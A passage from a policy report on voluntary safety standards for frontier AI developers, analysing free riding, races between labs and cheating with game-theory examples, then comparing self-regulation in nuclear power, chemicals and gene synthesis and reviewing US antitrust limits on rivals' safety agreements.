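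In the five-developer example, a reward of 7 for each developer that follows the standard would solve the problem. The reward might come from customers who pay more, insurers who charge less, or a government that buys only from developers that follow the standard. Following it would then cost a developer a net 3 and save it 4, so Halden would follow it regardless of what the others did.

A smaller reward can leave the industry with less safety than no reward at all. With a reward of 3, following the standard costs a net 7, and two followers come out 1 ahead. A group of three is then no longer stable, because the other two would carry on if the third left, so the stable group shrinks from three to two. This result depends heavily on the assumption that firms leave as soon as they would gain by it, but it is a reason not to assume that every small incentive improves safety.

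The evidence on such rewards is mixed. Potoski and Prakash cite an experiment in which female shoppers were more likely to buy clothes made under a programme to reduce water pollution, but men and shoppers at outlet stores were not. They also cite a study of 33/50, a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Inspections fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms, although the agency had promised participants no special treatment. By contrast, a 1985 report quoted by Barnett and King described insurance underwriters as ready to compare even chemical operations that posed no danger to the public with the Bhopal disaster. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones has no basis for charging the careful ones less.

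### How standards weaken

A reward for membership also attracts firms that want the label without doing the work. Suppose a developer gets the reward of 7 as long as it appears to follow the standard. If the other four are honest, a developer that only pretends saves 16 and collects 7, for a total of 23, while an honest one gets 17. The gap of 6 is the same as it was without the reward. If cheats lose the reward when caught, and the probability of being caught is still 0.3, the reward would have to exceed 20 to make honesty the better choice.

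King and Lenox distinguish two ways a voluntary standard can fail. Poor performers may join to disguise their records, which economists call adverse selection. Or firms may join in good faith and then do less than they promised because nobody checks, which is moral hazard. In either case the standard can become what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". Firms that all cite the same document look alike, whereas their separate responses to public pressure would have revealed something about each of them. After an accident, a firm can also argue that it followed accepted practice and so was not negligent.

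Potoski and Prakash list three remedies, which they call "swords": outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions. All three cost money, and stricter rules tend to attract fewer members. Very demanding rules may therefore leave most of the industry's risk outside the club, though outsiders can learn little about a company from its membership in a club that admits everyone.

Drafting by consensus tends to settle this conflict in favour of easier rules. Suppose four of the five developers already do everything in a proposed standard. Only the fifth would have to change its behaviour, so it has the most reason to object. If the drafters drop whatever it refuses to do, all five firms will comply, but the standard will prevent no additional accidents. Drafters can also keep a reluctant member by letting each firm set its own target, as the chemical industry's codes did for pollution.

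Writing down existing practice is still useful, because newcomers can learn from it and members may find it harder to abandon the practice later. Potoski and Prakash argue that an organisation's rules can be more credible than a single firm's promise because they are harder to change. ISO, for example, requires approval by two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting and three-quarters of all members voting, so its standards offer more assurance than one that six firms can rewrite among themselves.

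Large companies can also favour strict rules in order to put smaller rivals at a disadvantage, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. A large developer can spread the cost of a testing programme over many customers, while a small one may struggle to pay for it. Potoski and Prakash observe that small firms are often wary of voluntary programmes for this reason, while large firms tend to lead them because they have more to lose from a damaged reputation.

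A purely voluntary standard cannot raise a rival's costs, because the rival can ignore it. It can raise them once customers, insurers or governments insist on it, so the rewards that discourage free riding also let firms use the standard to harm competitors. Suppose a government agrees to buy only from firms that follow the standard, and the smallest developer drops out because it cannot afford the compliance cost of 10. If Halden then picks up business worth 12, it profits from the standard even if the standard prevents no accidents. Support for a strict standard is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Better tests are whether each costly requirement reduces risk and whether small firms have a cheaper way to meet the same aim. A small developer should not be exempt merely because it is small, since its model could be as dangerous as a large developer's.

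### An accident outside the group

The argument so far has assumed that each follower's safeguards bring a benefit that nobody else can take away. That is optimistic if the developers share a reputation. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that the worst performer largely determines its quality.

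If a sixth company never joins and has an even chance of an accident bad enough to wipe out the other firms' savings, the expected saving from each follower falls from 4 to 2. If all five original developers follow the standard, each saves 10, pays 10 and gains nothing. Halden would be 8 better off by leaving, so the penalty needed to keep it in rises from 20 to about 27. The Frontier Model Forum's members are arguably in a similar position, since the Chinese developers and xAI remain outside it.

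The effect reverses if the dangerous outsider would be Halden itself. Suppose that Halden's leaving the group of five creates an even chance of an accident that cancels everyone's savings, including its own. Leaving is then worth 8 instead of 16, which is less than the 10 Halden gets by staying. The same fragility that discourages careful firms can therefore make a potential defector more careful. But Halden would still leave if it believed the chance of an accident was below three in eight, and it might believe this because companies tend to be confident in their own precautions.

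### When the rivals are racing

The example also leaves out competition for customers. If a developer that skips the standard can release its model sooner and take business worth 6 from the others, its gain from leaving doubles to 12, so the penalty must also double, to 40.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this race among three labs. Each decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but the lab that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Slowing down reduces the danger because safety research has more time to catch up. In the model, a lab under a common rule for all three accepts a month of delay if it reduces the danger by at least 0.25%. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points reflect the ordinary loss from waiting,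 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than restraint by all of them. In Gan's main scenario, a race among three labs carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals slow down somewhat too, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to that pace would cut it to 6%.

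Gan's results also suggest a problem for standards that require safeguards without limiting speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls, to about 54%, so the safety work is worth having, but the extra capability research offsets part of the benefit.

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. Gan chose, rather than measured, how strongly competition drives the labs, setting it so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. This choice guarantees that the contest looks important. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in the race to 25%, the contest accounts for a smaller share of the extra risk from racing.

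Self-interest may be enough to make a developer choose safety if unsafe development is likely enough to hurt the developer itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two developers that must each choose to be always safe or always unsafe. Each earns 59 if both are safe. If one switches to unsafe development, it earns 121.6, unless its unsafe development causes it to lose everything. Below a 51.5% chance of that loss, unsafe development by both is the only stable outcome. Above 92.1%, only safe development by both is stable. Between those values, either outcome is stable, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A standard can help in that range even without penalties, because it gives each developer a reason to expect the other to be safe.

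### Repeated dealing and public promises

Real developers face the same choice repeatedly, which weakens Halden's temptation to take 16 instead of 10. Suppose the choice comes up every year and the others will stop cooperating once they notice cheating. Staying then brings 10 a year, while cheating brings 16 once and nothing afterwards. Halden does better by staying if it values next year's gains at more than 37.5% of this year's, a condition most companies easily meet. If the others take three years to notice, the threshold rises to about 72%. A company that fears bankruptcy, or expects the race to be over soon, might not meet it.

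Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of two AI firms. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can agree to keep pace with safety and threaten to race forever if either breaks the agreement. This threat works without a regulator or fines whenever both firms would earn more by keeping pace than by racing, provided the danger is not so high that racing in response would be irrational.

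Firms restrain each other only if the danger is large enough. With one set of values in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always race if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can be stable. In an example at 0.9, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it raced too. This small loss is enough to stop it from slowing down alone. Firms that think the danger is low will not restrain each other, even if they are wrong.

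Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a more capable model internally and gain a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. A standard that required developers to tell each other promptly about internal models could therefore support cooperation even without penalties.

Barrett also considered repeated dealing and was much less hopeful. The disagreement is partly about whether the injured parties would carry out their threat. After Halden cheats, the other four developers can punish it by abandoning the standard, but each would give up a gain of 6. They would be tempted to forgive Halden, and Halden may count on that. Barrett's model excludes threats that the parties would rather renegotiate than carry out. Fudenberg and Koh require only that racing back be in a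 firm's interest once its rival is racing. Their assumption suits competitors that distrust each other, while Barrett's seems closer to a small industry body whose members meet every few weeks.

Public promises can help because they make cheating easier to spot and more embarrassing. King and Lenox describe a school of thought that expects informal pressure to work without formal penalties. An association can publish the names of laggards, or peers can question their chief executives in a closed meeting. Members may also come to regard the standard as the right way to behave. In the five-developer example, lost trust works like any other penalty. If being caught breaking a promise would cost Halden 25 in lost customers and staff, a 0.3 chance of exposure is enough to deter it. But some developers' frameworks allow them to adjust their safeguards in response to what competitors do, which makes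 it harder to tell when they have broken a promise.

None of these models can supply the real costs and probabilities, and modest changes to them reverse the result. If each follower saved every developer 11 instead of 4, Halden would gain by following the standard even if no one else did. If the figure were 1.9, the standard would cost the developers more than it saved them even if all five followed it, although it might still be worth having for the public, whose losses the example ignores. Telling which case applies requires knowing what a safeguard costs in delayed sales, how much it reduces the chance of an accident and how often a developer that skipped it would get caught.

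## The record of industry-written standards in other fields

Other hazardous industries offer some evidence of how voluntary standards work. American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and companies that make DNA to order all wrote their own safety rules after events that alarmed the public. They checked compliance in very different ways, and only the chemical industry has data good enough to compare firms that joined its program with firms that did not.

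### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators made matters worse, and part of a reactor core melted. Blandford and May (2012) note in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that this kind of failure had already happened eleven times elsewhere, but the utilities had not told each other about it. Sharing that knowledge might have prevented the accident.

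A presidential inquiry called for stricter regulation and also told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), describes INPO in detail and considers it as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's figures date from about 2010.

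INPO and the Frontier Model Forum both draw their boards from their members, but most of INPO's directors are chief executives. INPO had about 400 employees, about 60 of them on long-term loan from utilities, and it matched industry salaries so that its inspectors would know at least as much as the people they inspected. Its first head was a retired admiral from the Navy's nuclear programme, which had an outstanding safety record. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $3.8 million for each of its 26 member utilities. If the Forum's six members paid at that rate, the Forum would have about $23 million a year, compared with the $3 million it reported for fiscal 2025.

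INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched staff handle simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO avoided checklists because the Three Mile Island inquiry had found that operators could believe a plant was safe merely because it met the formal requirements. It shared useful lessons with the whole industry on a private website, without naming the plant.

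Each site also received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

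The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Plant owners insured their own sites against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charged well-rated sites less. The company could look at the grades but not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover. According to the oil spill commission, no utility had ever tried.

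INPO could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and wrote increasingly blunt letters, but did not get a satisfactory response. Years after the first reports, its concerns prompted the NRC, which had the legal power INPO lacked, to order the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a plan for restarting, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

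*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account of INPO, draws on well over one hundred interviews. Rees considers INPO highly successful and attributes this partly to the utilities' dependence on each other, since another bad accident at any plant could have ruined them all. But Rees also stresses conditions that INPO did not create. In King and Lenox's summary, the industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

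American nuclear plants became safer. The oil spill commission reports that over three decades emergency shutdowns became much rarer and what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell by a factor of six. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO, because essentially every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no group of non-members for comparison. The NRC also changed after the accident, setting new equipment requirements and paying more attention to human error. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* partly credits these reforms. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also emphasises regulation and enforcement, along with the activists who had taught themselves to find faults in individual plants.

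Some improvements also paid for themselves. Blandford and May found that the industry was quicker to adopt lessons that made plants run more efficiently, such as standard operating procedures, than lessons that required spending up front to prevent a disaster that might never happen, such as flood defences. A plant that shuts down less often sells more electricity, so utilities already had a reason to reduce shutdowns.

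The absence of another American meltdown is fairly weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer. About 100 reactors running for 30 years amount to some 3,000 reactor-years. If the risk had been one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years and INPO had not reduced it, there would still have been about a 37% chance of seeing none.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders have trouble checking either concern because INPO's grades for plants are secret. Secrecy probably made the executives more candid with each other, but it left the public relying on the NRC to find out if a plant was dangerous.

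INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, may be a better test of what peer pressure can do by itself. Nuclear operators around the world set it up after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Blandford and May write that it lacks real authority and effective financial incentives, so it mainly shares information. They consider sharing information necessary but insufficient, and describe how warnings from earlier incidents still went unheeded before the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

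### Chemicals

In October 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes have emerged only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme by 2000.

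The American version had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Every member of the association had to adopt them. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for this, and one of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

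The pollution data do not support the oil spill commission's view that Responsible Care had worked through peer pressure, with executives from leading firms urging laggards to improve.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these firms were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, then estimated how much a facility would normally emit for its size and line of business. They classed a facility as relatively dirty if it emitted more than this.

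Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more for their size and type of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly, relative to similar facilities, than non-members did. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the firms that had not joined.

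Comparing members with non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. The programme might look less effective than it was if firms that found pollution hard to reduce joined to get help or protect their names, or more effective if firms that already planned to clean up were the keenest to join. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that removed any fixed differences between firms, and the programme's effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But this method uses only data from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox concluded that they had no evidence that the programme helped, and were more cautious about whether it did harm.

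Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but have no other effect on the outcome. For example, local pressure to clean up a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey may make the whole company more likely to join Responsible Care. Membership then also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where that pressure should have no direct effect. With many such cases, a researcher can estimate how membership affects a plant like the one in Louisiana. They also used as instruments whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed, and how common participation was in its part of the industry.

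The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of progress.

The failure to find a reduction is more reliable than the exact figure. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used a somewhat smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that the effect on pollution per employee was between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. The method also works only if lessons from one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another plant in the same company. If Dow's engineers used a solution from New Jersey in Louisiana, for example, the comparison would be unreliable. Standard statistical checks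 found no sign of this problem, but they cannot rule it out.

Accidents followed a different pattern. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%, from an implied level of about 4.3. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

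So the same programme may have prevented accidents while doing nothing to reduce pollution, or even increasing it. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. If the same holds for AI, shared guidance should work best for failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of its model weights.

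The association later added the outside checks that critics had called for. In 2002 a defender of the programme told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification.

Two studies found no measurable effect from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes in members' emissions with changes at other plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for the number and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have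 missed a modest effect, particularly on accidents, which are rare.

The content of the standard is a likely explanation. The original codes required companies to have certain procedures and staff, but not to cut pollution by any set amount. If the later system was similar, an auditor could honestly certify that a company had a waste-reduction programme even if its waste was not falling. The same could happen with an AI safety framework that requires developers to run a capability assessment but lets them decide what counts as a pass.

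### Gene synthesis

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to a customer's specification. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. The episode led companies, academics and officials to discuss how suppliers could recognise dangerous orders.

Five suppliers of synthetic DNA announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in November 2009, along with a protocol for screening customers and the DNA they ordered. At the time, the US government had guidelines for researchers who worked with recombinant DNA but none for the companies that synthesised it, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance in 2010. *Competitive Compliance*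 (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes that guidance and the consortium's protocol as closely similar.

That does not prove that officials copied the companies, since both had taken part in the earlier discussions. But the consortium did try to influence policy. One of its founders, Integrated DNA Technologies, presented the protocol to a presidential commission on bioethics, according to Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*. The department's guidance later influenced the consortium as well. When the consortium announced an updated protocol in 2018, it said that the new text complied with that guidance (SynBioBeta, 2018).

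ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* reproduces the announcement in which the consortium's founders estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, and AEI credits it with a majority of world capacity in 2026. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that the consortium does not require another test. A member's screening could therefore deteriorate for years without the consortium finding out.

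Market share is also a poor measure of how well DNA screening prevents misuse. An effective programme that covers 80% of a chemical industry's pollution can reduce most of it. But someone seeking dangerous DNA can choose where to order it, and needs only one supplier that does not check. Screening by the largest companies still helps because it stops careless buyers and leaves fewer places to try, but covering 80% of the market does not mean stopping 80% of determined buyers.

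Companies outside the consortium may also have lower costs if they skip screening, and the temptation to free ride grows as DNA gets cheaper. Software can do part of the screening, but an expert has to look at unclear results, and that expert's time does not get cheaper along with DNA. If screening costs a supplier $5 an order, it is 5% of the price of a $100 order. If competition brings the price down to $20, it is 25%, and a supplier that skips screening can undercut the others by a wide margin.

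Governments have tried to reduce this advantage through their own spending. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. In February 2026, more than sixteen years after the consortium's first protocol, AEI wrote that many major companies still screened voluntarily, and it argued for uniform standards.

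Nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented, because an attempted attack would be rare and might look like an ordinary rejected order. Outsiders could test whether suppliers notice suspicious orders, much as the Guardian reporter did, and repeat the test regularly. That would measure how well companies apply the protocol, but not how much safer the protocol makes the public.

### The three records compared

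| | Nuclear institute (INPO) | Responsible Care | Gene synthesis consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules | INPO's staff and experts on loan from utilities | The trade association and its members | Five leading suppliers |
| From what knowledge | Running plants, earlier incidents, naval practice | Managing chemical plants | Handling orders and customers |
| Who checked | Teams of peers, every two years | Each company itself, then outside certifiers from 2005 | The consortium, on admission |
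| What violators faced | Embarrassment before other executives, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Possible expulsion, never used for this by 2000 | Refusal of membership if they failed the entry test |
| What happened | Safety improved, but there were no non-members to compare | No reduction in pollution, probably fewer accidents | Most capacity covered, effect on misuse unknown |

All three industries had the expertise to write detailed rules. The nuclear industry spent more than the other two on checking that companies followed them, and its companies had more to lose if they failed. Three cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most, particularly since the nuclear industry had both the best checks and the strictest regulator.

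### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear utilities could help each other without losing customers to each other, but AI developers have much more to lose. If an inspector on loan from a competitor spent two weeks inside Halden, the imaginary developer, the inspector would probably learn what its unreleased models could do and when it planned to sell them. INPO removed a plant's name before circulating a lesson, but that hides the source better among 66 sites than among six companies whose models differ in well-known ways. The head of the federal offshore regulator raised a similar worry with the oil spill commission, warning that companies drilling offshore might resist inspections that revealed their technology to competitors.

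Aviation shows that competitors can share the work of safety when a public agency has the final say. Aircraft manufacturers compete, yet the Federal Aviation Administration relies on some of their own engineers to approve technical data. According to the oil spill commission, the number of major aviation accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this decline.

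Nuclear operators also had hazards that were easier to measure. They ran a small number of known designs at fixed sites for decades, and could track emergency shutdowns, safety system failures and workers' radiation exposure long before any meltdown. A frontier developer may replace its best model several times between two-yearly inspections. It also has no comparable record linking its test results to the probability of a catastrophe. A grade from 1 to 5 for AI developers would therefore depend much more on the inspectors' judgment, and a developer could more easily dispute a bad grade.

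The Frontier Model Forum's powers look more like those of the World Association of Nuclear Operators than those of INPO. It can pass on warnings, which would have been valuable before Three Mile Island, but a developer that ignores one does not risk losing its insurance or being shut down on the Forum's recommendation. Offshore drilling suggests how much outside rules can matter. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation.

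Gene synthesis is the closest parallel for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose among AI models just as they can choose among DNA suppliers. A standard adopted by the leading AI developers therefore protects people mainly while developers outside the group have less capable models. The nuclear industry is a closer parallel for accidents inside a developer's own operations, where each company's precautions reduce its own risk whatever the others do.

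Before the meltdown at Three Mile Island, officials told Rees, each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself". The utilities began to cooperate only after the accident. Frontier developers, to their credit, set up their Forum without waiting for a disaster, but they may not accept anything as intrusive as INPO's inspections until they have had one. Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, expected an industry to need help with this, and in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) he called for a body like INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority".

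The American Petroleum Institute already wrote standards for the oil industry, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry representatives told the commission that the institute's safety standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that nearly every operator could easily reach. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so the regulations had the same weaknesses. The commission wanted any new safety body to be independent of the institute. The Forum's policy against lobbying avoids part of this problem, but the Forum still needs wording that all its members can accept.

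Even a body with the right structure could face legal difficulties if it tried to discipline its members. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little control over how its members applied the codes. The oil spill commission expected drilling companies to want assurances that working together on safety would not later expose them to antitrust claims.

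## What competition law lets rivals agree on

The drilling companies had reason to ask for assurances. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means the firms cannot defend the agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Customers and rivals who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

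The law allows competitors to meet, but an illegal agreement does not have to be in writing. A court can infer one from what firms said to each other and did afterwards. A discussion of safety tests can easily turn to when each company's next model will be ready for testing, which rivals would normally keep secret. Standards also affect what firms sell. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court called agreement on a product standard "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products".

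### Possible agreements, in order of risk

| Agreement | Legal risk | State of American law |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Low | Settled: firms may develop tests together if they do not use them to shut out rivals |
| Threat information | Low | Limits mostly perceived: in 2014 the antitrust agencies called well-designed sharing of cyber threats unlikely to cause concern |
| Minimum safeguards | Moderate | Settled that the rule of reason normally applies, undecided how it applies to frontier AI |
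| Joint refusal to deal with firms that do not comply | High | Settled that powerful firms may not use a biased test to cut off a rival, undecided for a fair safety test |
| Joint slowdown or release schedule | Very high | Settled that firms may not restrict output because they think competition is harmful, undecided whether a safety slowdown counts as that |

If Halden, the imaginary developer, designs an uplift study with four rivals, each company can still decide for itself whether to run it and how to act on the result. The companies get a better test and compete as before. They can also warn each other about a new jailbreak without discussing prices, customers or launch dates.

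The Frontier Model Forum is cautious about distillation partly because of a perceived limit in competition law. Warning a competitor about a suspicious pattern of queries resembles the sharing that the agencies approved in 2014. If the companies then agreed not to serve a particular customer, that would be a joint refusal to deal. It is safer for each company to receive the warning and decide for itself whether to close the account.

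Minimum safeguards are riskier because they can raise rivals' costs. They are easier to defend if each one reduces a real danger and firms can meet the same aim in other ways. The agreement also has to leave members free to do more. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission did not object to them standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. AI developers could probably agree on a minimum number of weeks for red-teaming, but not on a maximum.

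A joint refusal to deal could supply the penalty that voluntary standards need in economic models, but it carries much more legal risk. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests a gas association used to reject its burner, and that gas companies would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. Forum members Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computing power that many AI developers need. If they agreed to rent it only to developers that followed the Forum's guidance, an excluded developer could make much the same complaint.

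Expelling a member from the Forum would be legally safer. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat expulsion from a buying cooperative as illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed in order to compete. An expelled AI developer could still train and sell models.

A joint slowdown most resembles the conduct that antitrust law exists to prevent. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". In 1969, the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment,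 and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers would have a better motive, because they would be delaying a danger rather than pollution controls, but their agreement would also limit how fast competitors improve their products.

### Bias inside a standards body

Two Supreme Court cases show how a standards process can go wrong even when the organisation running it has a legitimate purpose.

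The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a widely adopted safety code for boilers. In the early 1970s, Hydrolevel, a small company that sold a device to cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, won a customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter from McDonnell & Miller asking ASME whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, complied with the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote the reply. The reply implied that such a device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers.

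In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although its leadership had not approved the scheme and ASME gained nothing from it. The volunteers had acted with apparent authority, meaning outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for ASME. The Court reasoned that liability would give standards bodies a strong incentive to stop members from misusing the organization's name. An industry body whose working groups consist of competitors' employees therefore needs to check who drafts its interpretations as well as its standards. If Halden's biosafety lead answered a query on whether a rival's safeguards met the Forum's guidance, the Forum could be liable for a biased reply.

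*Allied Tube* concerned a 1980 vote by the National Fire Protection Association on whether its electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in a building. Steel conduit manufacturers feared the competition, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where they used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct the recruits. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

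Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit manufacturer, argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, since many states and cities adopted the code as law. The Court rejected this defence because the association was private and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. Allied was liable for the harm plastic conduit suffered in the market from losing the vote, even though the jury had found that Allied broke none of the association's rules. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but only if they rest on objective expert judgment and follow a procedure that prevents interested members from biasing the result.

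The Frontier Model Forum is less exposed to competition law than either association as long as its guidance has little commercial effect. Its exposure would increase if governments or large customers began to require that guidance.

### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress responded to the risk of liability with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying body's standard-setting under the rule of reason. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. The Act does not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, or exchanging commercial information that the standard does not require.

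To qualify, a body must have procedures that provide for openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after the body has considered and answered objections.

The Frontier Model Forum probably does not qualify in its present form. Its members may well reach consensus among themselves, but only frontier developers can join, they hold every board seat, and the published membership terms give outsiders no vote or right of appeal. Its briefs also may not count as voluntary consensus standards under the Act. INCITS, the accredited committee now working on a formal framework for frontier AI, is a much better fit because ANSI requires accredited bodies to have open and balanced procedures. The separate body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have to meet the same tests.

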